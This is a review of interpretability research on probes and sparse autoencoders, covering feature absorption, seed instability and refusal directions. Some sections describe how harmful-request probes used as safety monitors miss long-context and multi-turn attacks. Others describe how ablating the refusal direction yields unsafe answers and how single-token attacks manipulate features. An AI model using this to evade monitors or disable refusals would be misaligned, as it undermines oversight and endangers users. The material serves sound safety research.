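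A short calculation predicts the winner. Let **a** be the change in the average activation when a passage is in Spanish instead of English, and **b** the change when it is code instead of prose. Relative to the overall average, Spanish code lies at (**a** + **b**)/2 and English prose at −(**a** + **b**)/2. A simple probe uses the direction between them, **a** + **b**. Spanish prose lies at (**a** − **b**)/2, so its score is

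½(**a** − **b**) · (**a** + **b**) = ½(|**a**|² − |**b**|²).

If **a** has length 3 and **b** has length 2, the score is 2.5, and the probe acts as a language detector, grouping Spanish prose with Spanish code. The angle between **a** and **b** cancels out, so only their lengths matter. The calculation assumes that the two changes add and that the remaining variation is the same in every direction, which is only roughly true of real activations.

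The experiments supported this account. The researchers gave each property a single strength, and the stronger property won in 96.5% of the pairs not used to calculate the strengths. For probes, strength closely followed the length of the activation change. Spanish was among the strongest properties, while lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest. So if the lies in a training set also differ from the honest passages in style, a probe will tend to learn the style.

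Making the weaker property more blatant, such as by making every sentence a lie, changed which property the probe tracked in only one of 663 comparisons. Describing the intended property in the prompt also had little effect. Adding passages that broke the correlation between the properties helped, and the number of these passages mattered more than their share of the training set. An AI system ran most of the experiments, and the researcher who directed them thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong but the overall account was probably right.

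### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Probes for harmful requests also often fail on unfamiliar data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from ordinary instructions. The probes were over 98% accurate on familiar data, but on two unfamiliar collections of malicious prompts they recognised between 0% and 43%, depending on the model and training data. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on familiar data, usually with over 95% accuracy.

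To see what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of malicious prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o also changed the structure of the harmless versions, accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100%. Alarming words also led the probes to flag 40 to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process?".

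When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly, three of them correctly classified 96.5 to 99.8% of the same two malicious collections, including prompts that the probes missed. This suggests probe error, but it isn't conclusive, because the question may have caused the model to compute something that it doesn't represent when it only processes a request.

Probes trained on harder examples rely less on words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used XSTest, which pairs questions like the Python one with harmful questions containing the same alarming words. On held-out question types, probes on four base models scored between 0.878 and 0.931, while the best text-only classifier scored 0.728.

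Much of this advantage disappeared on OR-Bench, a separate collection of harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful, where the text classifier scored 0.640. The table gives the probes' AUROC on OR-Bench and the percentage of each kind of prompt that they flagged at their default threshold. It also gives the percentage they flagged of ordinary instructions from another dataset.

| Base model | AUROC | Harmful, flagged (%) | Harmless but alarming, flagged (%) | Ordinary, flagged (%) |
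|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.747 | 67 | 29 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.669 | 59 | 35 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.702 | 70 | 42 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.840 | 81 | 29 | 0 |

The probes' false alarms are concentrated on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, so a test that used only ordinary instructions would have revealed few of them. The probes also missed 19 to 41% of the harmful prompts, and they missed far more when the threshold was chosen on XSTest. A threshold that caught 90% of harmful prompts on XSTest caught only 19 to 34% on OR-Bench, because harmful prompts generally scored lower there.

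Tsatsos did not train a probe on OR-Bench, so the results don't show how many of these mistakes are probe errors. Some may not be mistakes, since the labels came from the benchmark's moderation process.

### Reusing a probe after further training

Tsatsos mainly tested whether a probe still works after developers train the model further. For each base model, Tsatsos applied the probe unchanged to a chat version and to a version trained on reasoning text written by DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

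A 35-degree rotation should do only modest damage. If harmful and harmless prompts form two equally round clouds, a probe that is off by 35 degrees keeps cos 35°, or 82%, of the distance between them relative to their spread. That would lower an AUROC of 0.93 to about 0.89. On the reasoning models, the old probes did better, keeping 88 to 98% of the separation, probably because part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's direction, where it has no effect on the score.

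Tsatsos found no clear relation between the angle and the change in AUROC. This doesn't contradict the findings on truth probes, because the angles ranged only from 17 to 35 degrees, and the geometry implies little loss at angles that small. Thresholds were less stable than rankings. The same probes flagged 38–68% of the harmless but alarming prompts on the reasoning models, up from 29–42%.

### Very long prompts

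A probe can also fail because of how it combines scores from different tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used short prompts to train probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then tested the probes on harmful requests surrounded by computer code, in prompts that could approach a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99.13% of these requests, compared with 13.69% of those in short prompts.

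Averaging scores over all tokens explains most of why these detectors miss harmful content in long prompts. Suppose each of 100 harmful tokens scores 10 and every other token scores −1. With these same token scores, the average is 4.5 in a 200-token prompt but almost exactly −1 in a 900,000-token prompt.

Another linear probe, trained in the same way but scored by the highest value of a running average, missed only 1.73% of the long attacks. The information was still readable from individual tokens, but the plain average had hidden it. However, the new scoring also flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% for the plain average, because a longer prompt gives more chances for a few tokens to score highly by accident. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

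Kramár and colleagues selected a design that takes a weighted average within each ten-token window and uses the highest result. It missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of harmless long prompts, even though its training prompts were all short. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. The researchers also found that sending the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model gave fewer errors than using the probe or the language model alone.

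The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks in which the harmful intent emerged over several turns of conversation. It also flagged 6.7% of short, legitimate security questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the same mistake on 14.1% of these questions when prompted to classify them, so a better probe direction might not remove all of the false alarms.

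## Whether sparse autoencoders recover features reliably enough to test

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it could reveal errors in features that nobody thought to look for. But it is also a trained network and makes errors of its own. If its entry named "harmful requests" does not activate on a harmful request, the language model may not have represented the harm, or the autoencoder may have missed it. Likewise, the extra entries that typos activate and the lower reconstruction error on adversarially trained ResNets could reflect either the network under study or the autoencoder.

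### What training rewards

Write z for the list of strengths that the autoencoder's first part, the encoder, gives the dictionary entries for an activation x, and x̂ for the reconstruction that the second part, the decoder, builds from them. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the active entries, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ makes that total smaller but the reconstruction less accurate. The directions must have length one, since otherwise training could keep lowering the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. A popular variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k strongest entries for each activation.

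Neither term of the training loss compares the dictionary with the features the model uses, because nobody knows what those features are. Researchers hope that the sparse description with the lowest loss will use the same directions as the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activations that combined 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct number of dictionary entries and the correct sparsity.

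When some features were far more common than others, all four kinds of autoencoder captured about 71% of the variance in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%, almost all of them among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK, a similar design, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features and still captured about two-thirds of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has learned the right directions. A dictionary is most likely to lack rare features, which is a problem for studying unusual inputs.

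### Absorption

The objective can also make the autoencoder miss occurrences of a feature that its dictionary does contain. Suppose a model has one feature for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", at right angles and each with strength 1 when present. The "short" feature never appears without the "starts with S" feature. The autoencoder can give each feature its own entry, or it can point the "short" entry halfway between the two directions and switch the "starts with S" entry off whenever "short" appears.

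| Input | Strengths with separate entries | Total | Strengths with a merged entry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another word starting with S | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| "short" | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both solutions reconstruct every activation exactly, but the merged one has a lower penalty, so training favours it. The encoder can easily produce it by giving the "short" direction a weight of −1 in the general entry, which makes that entry's sum on "short" 1 − 1 = 0. The general entry then looks like a detector of words starting with S but misses "short" every time. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

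"A Is for Absorption" reproduced feature absorption in a toy model with four features at right angles in 50 dimensions. The general feature was present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The autoencoder's latent for the general feature did not activate when the specific feature was present, so it missed a fifth of the general feature's occurrences. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. These activations had no superposition, so interference between features can't explain the misses.

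The "short" example comes from a real dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Entry 6510 detects words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.81. But it does not fire on "short", where entry 1085 fires instead. A linear probe on the same activation still detects the initial S, and the model can still name the letter. Entry 1085's direction overlaps with the probe about a fifth as much as entry 6510's does, but entry 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S".

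Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by switching off entries in the dictionary. Switching off entry 1085 reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other entry. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from the entry's direction, switching it off had little effect. This shows that the model had the "starts with S" feature, although the dictionary missed it.

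They measured absorption as a share of the words the probe classified correctly. A word counted if the main entries did not fire and a single other entry, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the answer. Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably underestimates the problem, because it leaves out cases where several entries share the absorbed feature or the main entry fires weakly. It also covers only first letters, which form an unusually clean hierarchy.

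A dictionary can also merge distinct features. *HiPACE* (2026) considers one that represents "apple", "banana" and "pear" with a shared "fruit" direction and drops what distinguishes them. Suppose k such features are active and each has a distinguishing part of size α. Dropping these parts adds kα² to the reconstruction error but removes k − 1 active entries, each with a sparsity penalty of λ, so merging lowers the total loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active features and about 0.31 for five. A higher λ can therefore leave a dictionary with no entry for "apple", even if the model distinguishes apples from other fruit.

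### Different random seeds

Absorption follows from the objective, but other properties of a dictionary depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the entries of the two dictionaries one to one to maximize the average cosine between partners, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. An entry counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7.

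In Pythia-160M, a small language model, 42% of about 33,000 entries were shared between dictionaries, compared with 30% of 131,000 in Llama 3 8B. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the entries in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Some unmatched entries looked meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written description predicted its activity well, but its cosine similarity to its assigned partner in another dictionary was only about 0.1.

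Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a less pessimistic reading in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each entry reappeared in the other runs, again requiring a cosine of 0.7. About 52% of the entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The unstable entries fired less often and mostly tracked surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable entries, even when four times as many were removed, which more than offset their lower frequency. But the test used ordinary text, and a rare feature might matter mainly on unusual inputs.

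The unstable directions also covered much the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder finds the right region of activation space but divides it differently each time. They reproduced this with artificial activations in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared almost perfectly from run to run, but those in the plane did so only about a quarter of the time.

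The agreement between subspaces in GPT-2 is less striking because the subspaces are large. The unstable entries spanned about 60% of the layer's dimensions, as measured by effective rank, which estimates how many directions a set of vectors effectively uses. Two subspaces of that size overlap a great deal even if they are unrelated.

A reproducible subspace is also not enough to test a single feature. Suppose one dictionary describes a plane with two perpendicular directions and another uses the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. An input that activates one entry in the first dictionary activates both entries equally in the second, and the activations don't show which description is right. The cosine between directions 45 degrees apart is 0.71, so these entries would still count as matched.

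More training helps only up to a point. In GPT-2, the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of entries strictly matched those from the larger run after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the larger run's.

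Both seed studies found that autoencoders trained with the penalty on total strength were more stable than TopK. In GPT-2, only 0.3 to 0.6% of their entries were unstable, but their reconstructions were worse. However, stability does not guarantee correct features. TopK and BatchTopK were almost equally stable in GPT-2, yet one recovered nearly all of Korznikov and colleagues' equally common features and the other almost none.

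### Random networks and random dictionaries

Because there are tens of thousands of entries, researchers usually have a language model write the descriptions and then test them. In one test, a language model is given a description and some passages with highlighted words, and predicts whether the entry fires on those words. A high score suggests that the description fits.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this test to transformers with random weights. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They trained autoencoders on the activations and scored 100 entries from each. In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, especially at larger sizes. As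 a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's starting vector, and the scores fell to near chance.

The likely reason is that a random network still preserves information about which token it received. An entry that fires only on the word "lion" is easy to describe, whether or not the network has learned anything about lions. Heap and colleagues found that entries from random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens in every layer. In trained models, later layers had entries that responded to a wider variety of tokens. The test therefore shows that a description fits an entry's activity, but not that the model learned the feature in training.

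Seed stability does distinguish a trained model from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a random GPT-2, most of the stable entries disappeared, although the descriptions could still score highly.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the model. In one version, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they trained the directions but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. In a third, they fixed a random encoder and trained the decoder. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 for detecting concepts using a few dictionary entries. On a causal test, which changes one attribute of a subject and checks that the others stay the same, they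 scored 0.73 compared with 0.72.

These restricted autoencoders still learn a good deal, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees and a trained encoder can choose useful combinations of random directions. The results show that a dictionary can score well on the usual tests, including a causal one, when its directions have barely adapted to the model, but they don't show that trained dictionaries are random.

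### Changing one word

An unreliable dictionary could also respond to changes in the text that hardly affect the model. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) looks for such changes in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. The attacker knows the weights of the model and the autoencoder, and may replace one token of a short text or add one at the end. The attack aims either to change the whole set of active entries or to switch a particular entry on or off. It uses gradients to shortlist tokens, tries them, and keeps the one that works best.

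A single token was often enough to nearly double the overlap between a text's active entries and those of an unrelated text, or to cut the overlap with the original entries to 20 to 30%. An attacker targeting individual entries could manipulate over 60% of them, or about 90% when trying to switch them off. These figures average over every position in the text, so an attacker who chose the best position would do better. The attack consistently failed to switch on the entries that were least active on the original text, probably because many of them never activate on any input.

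To find out whether the model or the encoder was fragile, Li and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations to detect one broad property in each dataset, such as whether a prompt was harmful or a headline was about business. The attacks raised the probes' miss rate by at most 4.5 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the attacks barely changed the model's own representation and that the weakness lies in the autoencoder.

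This is good evidence for the broad properties but weaker evidence for the individual entries. An activation could still indicate that a headline is about business but no longer indicate that it concerns a merger. The new token may also introduce a property, in which case an entry that fires on that property is correct. The texts were only about 5 to 30 tokens long, so one token was a sizeable part of each.

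A test with harmless edits supports the same conclusion. Replacing one word with a synonym left only 66 to 73% of the most active entries in place, though it never switched any of the individually selected entries on or off. Some of the lost entries may simply track particular words. A more direct test would be to train a probe for the same property as the attacked entry, then check whether the probe still detects that property when the entry stops activating.

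An attack can target a model's behaviour or the features a sparse autoencoder reads from its activations. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) studied the first kind and found that passing a model's activations through an autoencoder generally made the model harder to jailbreak.

### Shifted text and new combinations

If dictionary entries corresponded to the model's concepts, classifiers built from them should cope well with unfamiliar text. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested such classifiers, called probes, on Gemma 2 9B with 113 yes-or-no tasks. They trained each probe on the entries whose average strength differed most between the two answers. Eight of the tasks also had shifted test sets, with translated text, altered names or harder examples. On these, the dictionary probes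 often generalised worse than ordinary probes trained on the full activations.

In one task, the probe had to tell whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single entry in the autoencoder's dictionary achieved an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 when the test sentences were in French. When the phrase was translated into 15 languages, the entry responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French.

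If the entry represents the English phrase, its label is wrong, but it didn't miss an instance of what it represents. The result doesn't show whether Gemma has a feature for living rooms that works in both languages. The researchers also considered whether the dictionary probes relied on irrelevant entries, but removing the ones a language model judged irrelevant raised the AUROC by only 0.024 on this task and 0.052 on another.

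Labels can be wrong too. One sparse autoencoder entry appeared to detect ungrammatical sentences but often fired on sentences that a standard dataset labels as grammatical. When three large language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, their vote disagreed with about 25% of the labels. Where the two differed, the entry agreed with the vote more often than an ordinary probe did. Many of the entry's apparent false alarms were therefore probably correct.

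In tests on artificial data, sparse autoencoders failed on new combinations of familiar features mainly because the directions in their dictionaries were substantially wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoder, which computes all the feature strengths in one quick step learned from familiar combinations, with a slower search for the best sparse set of strengths for each activation. The search handled new combinations almost perfectly when it was given the true directions. With the autoencoder's own dictionary, it brought no meaningful improvement, even when it started from the encoder's answer.

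Better dictionaries are possible on a small scale. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also used the slow search to learn the directions, alternating between estimating the strengths and updating the dictionary. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, the average correlation between true and recovered strengths rose from about 0.5 to about 0.98 as the training set grew to 1,000 examples. The autoencoders did not match this even with more data. But with 5,000 features, the slow method also failed, and the directions it learned had an average cosine of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

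They also tried the slow method on Gemma 2 2B, using eight text-classification tasks. Probes trained on the feature strengths it found averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% for the full activations. The training and test texts came from the same datasets, so the results show that the method is practical for a real model, but not whether it handles new combinations in that model.

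### Checks for a study of feature errors

Before attributing an error to the model, a researcher can train several dictionaries with different seeds and see whether the error recurs. For false alarms and misses, this means checking whether matched entries fail on the same inputs, not only whether they share a direction. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two entries can share a direction but never fire on the same input, or always fire together but point at right angles. A recurring error may still come from absorption, because all the dictionaries train on the same objective. A researcher who finds a consistent miss should therefore check whether a more specific entry fires instead.

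A random-network baseline repeats the procedure, from training the dictionary to counting the errors, on a model with random weights. If that dictionary's entries miss rewordings or respond to typos as often as the trained model's entries do, the errors are weak evidence of what the trained model learned. Korznikov and colleagues' restricted dictionaries can serve as a second baseline, on the trained model.

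The researcher can then test causally whether the model behaves as if the feature were wrong. Suppose the "harmful requests" entry does not activate on a harmful request. If the model refuses because of the harm, and switching off some other entry stops the refusal, the model had the feature and the dictionary missed it, as with "short". If the model complies and a well-tested probe on the same activation also detects no harm, a real feature error becomes more likely. For a suspected false alarm, the researcher can switch the entry off and see whether the mistaken behaviour stops. The effect should be larger than that of switching off similarly active entries from a restricted dictionary, since restricted dictionaries did as well as trained ones at causal editing.

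## Where features sit in large transformers

To test whether a feature is wrong, a researcher has to know where in the model to read it. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders usually read each feature from a single direction at one layer, which works only if the feature is represented there. In papers, the term "localised" may refer to this kind of representation or to something much looser.

### Five meanings of "localised"

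| Where the feature sits | What a researcher has to find | Failure analysis that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron | One entry of the activation that tracks the property | Switching off single neurons, as in the work on typos |
| A direction | A weighted sum of entries that tracks the property | Calculating interference from angles |
| A small subspace or curve | Several numbers that track the property together | Checking a property with many values, such as a count |
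| A layer | The depth at which the property becomes readable | Flagging unusual activations, choosing where to put a probe |
| A circuit | The attention heads and perceptrons that compute or use the property | Explaining why a readout went wrong |

Predicting errors from the angles between feature directions is one of the more demanding analyses, because it requires a direction for the feature and for everything likely to interfere with it. A concept may also have more than one direction. Lu and colleagues represented each fact by one direction but each language by a set of directions.

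If activations are sums of a few directions at a time, there is some theoretical reason to think that one set of directions is the right one. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) assumes that each activation combines at most K directions from a dictionary, and that the inputs cover every combination of features. Under these assumptions, any other dictionary that efficiently trades off its size against the number of directions it uses per input must use at least 2K directions for some inputs. A feature can therefore have a definite direction, even though today's dictionaries change from one training run to the next. The theorem doesn't show that real activations meet its conditions.

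### The refusal direction

The best-known single direction controls whether a chat model refuses a request. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, found it by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Chat models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but they refused fewer and gave unsafe answers when the researchers removed the direction from the activations at every layer and token. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions.

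Neither test shows that a model has only one such direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two findings from 2025 that revise the single-direction account. Wollschläger and colleagues found multidimensional cones containing infinitely many directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, at different tokens of the prompt. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

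Zhao and colleagues' result matters for counting feature errors. A researcher who mistook the refusal direction for the model's harm feature would count such a jailbreak as an error in the harm feature, even though the model had represented the harm correctly and failed at a later step.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions with missing information. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, which the researchers take as evidence that the directions are distinct.

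The angles don't show how much the kinds of refusal have in common, because ten of the 11 directions start from the same set of harmless prompts. If that set and two unrelated sets of prompts were all equally far apart, they would form a triangle with 60-degree angles, and the directions from the harmless set to the other two would have a cosine of about 0.5.

Adding any of the 11 directions raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests similarly, and the choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. Similarly, sparse autoencoders found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and others specific to a few. One direction is therefore enough to control refusal, but measuring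 activations along it would miss some of the reasons for refusing.

### Predicting wrong answers from the variables a model uses

Some directions affect what a model does, while others merely correlate with a label. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether features of the first kind are a better guide to errors on unfamiliar inputs. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct five tasks:

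- naming whichever of two people a sentence mentions only once
- deciding whether a price lies within a range
- naming the country that a city is in
- answering multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU
- obeying an instruction not to answer questions about Harry Potter.

For each task, the researchers started from a simple algorithm that earlier work had identified. The algorithm for the price task, for example, has two intermediate variables, whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound. The researchers searched for a small subspace that holds each variable. To test a candidate subspace, they ran the model on two inputs, copied the subspace's contents from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed as it would in the algorithm. The best subspaces had at most 256 of the layer's 4,096 dimensions and lay in layers 8 to 18.

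Their main method, counterfactual simulation, uses the same copying to predict whether the model's answer to a new input is correct. In the name task, the variable records whether the name mentioned only once came first or second. Suppose the correct value for the new input is "second". The researchers copy the variable from that input into several prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the model then names the second person each time, it probably computed the variable properly on the new input, so the method predicts a correct answer.

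Huang and colleagues compared counterfactual simulation with the model's confidence in its answer and with probes trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. They chose ten changes to the inputs that lowered the model's accuracy without changing the task. Counterfactual simulation raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods and did best in eight of the ten settings. The table shows six of the settings and, for confidence, gives the best result from four versions.

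| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Probe on the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, different currency symbol | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Name, Chinese names | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Country, prompt in another language | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.808 |
| Country, all examples from Suriname | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Exam questions, distracting extra option | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
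| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |

For the price task, a test on familiar inputs alone would have favoured the method that held up worse under the shift. On those inputs, the probe on the last token scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. When the currency symbol changed, the probe fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation to 0.856.

Part of the gain comes from where the probe is placed. Huang and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the subspaces that hold the variables. In the six settings where those subspaces weren't at the last token of the prompt, these probes had an average AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.70 for the probes on the last token.

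A feature can strongly affect the model's answer and still predict errors poorly. This was true of some subspaces in earlier layers, probably because the model easily computes the variables they encode whether or not its final answer is right.

The method also depends on knowing the algorithm the model uses. For the exam questions, the researchers knew how models select one of the listed options but not how they solve the problems. The method's advantage over confidence was small there, and confidence did slightly better on familiar questions. The method also predicts wrong answers rather than feature errors. A poor score could mean that the variable's value is unclear or that the model stores it somewhere else on this input.

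### Decoys in a gridworld

The clearest case of geometry predicting a specific feature error comes from a much smaller transformer. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* examines a model trained to imitate an agent on a small grid. The agent starts beside a key or a ball, which serves as its instruction, then walks down a corridor and has to turn towards the matching object at the end. The model receives each view of the grid as a sum of learned 256-dimensional vectors, including one for each object at each position.

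The instruction's position in the view depends on where the agent is standing. The researchers took the vectors for keys and balls at several of these positions and found the direction along which they varied most. This direction accounted for 60% of the variance and separated keys from balls regardless of position. Since the view is a sum of such vectors, keys and balls contribute to the readout along this direction with opposite signs. The researchers therefore predicted that two balls, placed where the instruction could appear if the agent stood elsewhere, would outweigh a real key beside the agent.

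They were largely right. The two decoys usually shifted the model's preference between left and right by 80 to 90% as much as replacing the key with a ball did, although no training view had contained such a combination. Changing the readout directly, without decoys, had similar effects. The same decoys also fooled a second model trained on the same data.

The effects of single decoys were less predictable. In one arrangement, one decoy had 43% of the effect of the pair and the other had 3%. In another, reversing the instruction feature did not reverse the turn. Arguably, a ball in a place where instructions sometimes appear is also real evidence of a ball instruction, which would make the correct readout less certain than for a slightly altered photograph.

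The prediction was possible because the model's designers made its input a sum of separate objects, much like the toy networks' inputs. In a language model, most features of interest depend on many tokens and several layers, so a researcher can't find every contribution to a readout by looking at the input vectors.

### A feature that tracked failures without causing them

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, started instead from a model's failures and looked for a feature behind them. They gave GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, 300 versions of the name task, in which one person gives an object to another. The model answered 239 correctly. They then used a published sparse autoencoder for one layer, with 24,576 entries, and ranked the entries by how differently they fired on failures and successes.

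The top feature, labelled "cryptographic keys", was on average 56 times as active on the failures. It responded to prompts in which the object was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts (93.3%), compared with 7.5% of the rest. One possible explanation is that door keys activate a feature for encryption keys, and this mistaken activation disrupts the model's choice of name.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested this explanation and found little support for it. When they removed the entry's contribution from the activations, the model answered two of the 45 prompts correctly instead of three. A classifier trained on the raw activations predicted failures as well as one trained on the 100 top-ranked entries, with AUROCs of 0.929 and 0.927. In each of five randomly generated sets of prompts, the model failed on at least 75% of the prompts with keys, but this entry ranked first in only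 one set.

The entry seems to have done little more than detect the word "keys". It was active on 42 failures and three successes, exactly the counts among prompts containing that word. A rule that predicts failure whenever a prompt contains "keys" would have the same AUROC as the entry, 0.84.

The failures may have a grammatical cause, since "The keys to" often continues with "the car" or "the house", and the scoring counted any first word other than the right name as a failure. The experiment doesn't rule out an internal cause either, because several entries together, or an earlier layer, might be responsible. It's also unclear whether this was a feature error, because language models wrote the entry's label, and "keys of any kind" might be a better one.

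### Familiar names and invented answers

A feature can also track what the model can recall. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find directions that indicate whether a model recognises a name, such as an athlete's or a film's, as one it can recall facts about. The autoencoders were trained on a base model, but the directions also affected whether the chat version declined to answer. In a preliminary analysis, the researchers found that the directions disrupt attention heads that normally carry facts about the name to the last token.

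Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude, in which features for known names suppress a pathway that makes it decline to answer. Sify's *AI Hallucinations Are a Lie* recounts an experiment with a fictional person, Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the known-name features and suppressed the pathway for declining, Claude confidently invented an answer.

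Features that fire on names the model recognizes would suit a study of feature errors well, because a researcher can check what the model knows about a person by asking it other questions. If such a feature fires on a made-up name, that is a false positive, and the model may then invent facts about a person who doesn't exist.

In the Batkin experiment, the researchers forced the known-name features on. The result shows that wrongly active features can help produce an invented answer, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. A model might also recognise a scientist correctly and then invent the title of a paper, in which case recall failed even though the known-name feature was correct.

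### Counting along a curve

Numbers are harder to represent with a single direction. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens instead of characters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line already contains. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which lay along a twisting curve. The researchers changed whether the model broke the line by replacing the part of an activation in those six dimensions with the average for a different count.

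A linear probe explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, so a study that used only the probe might have reported a single "count" direction. The curve gives the model better resolution than a straight line would. Fitting 150 counts on a line would require either very long activations or gaps so small that noise would blur neighbouring counts together. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbours apart while all the activations stay about the same length.

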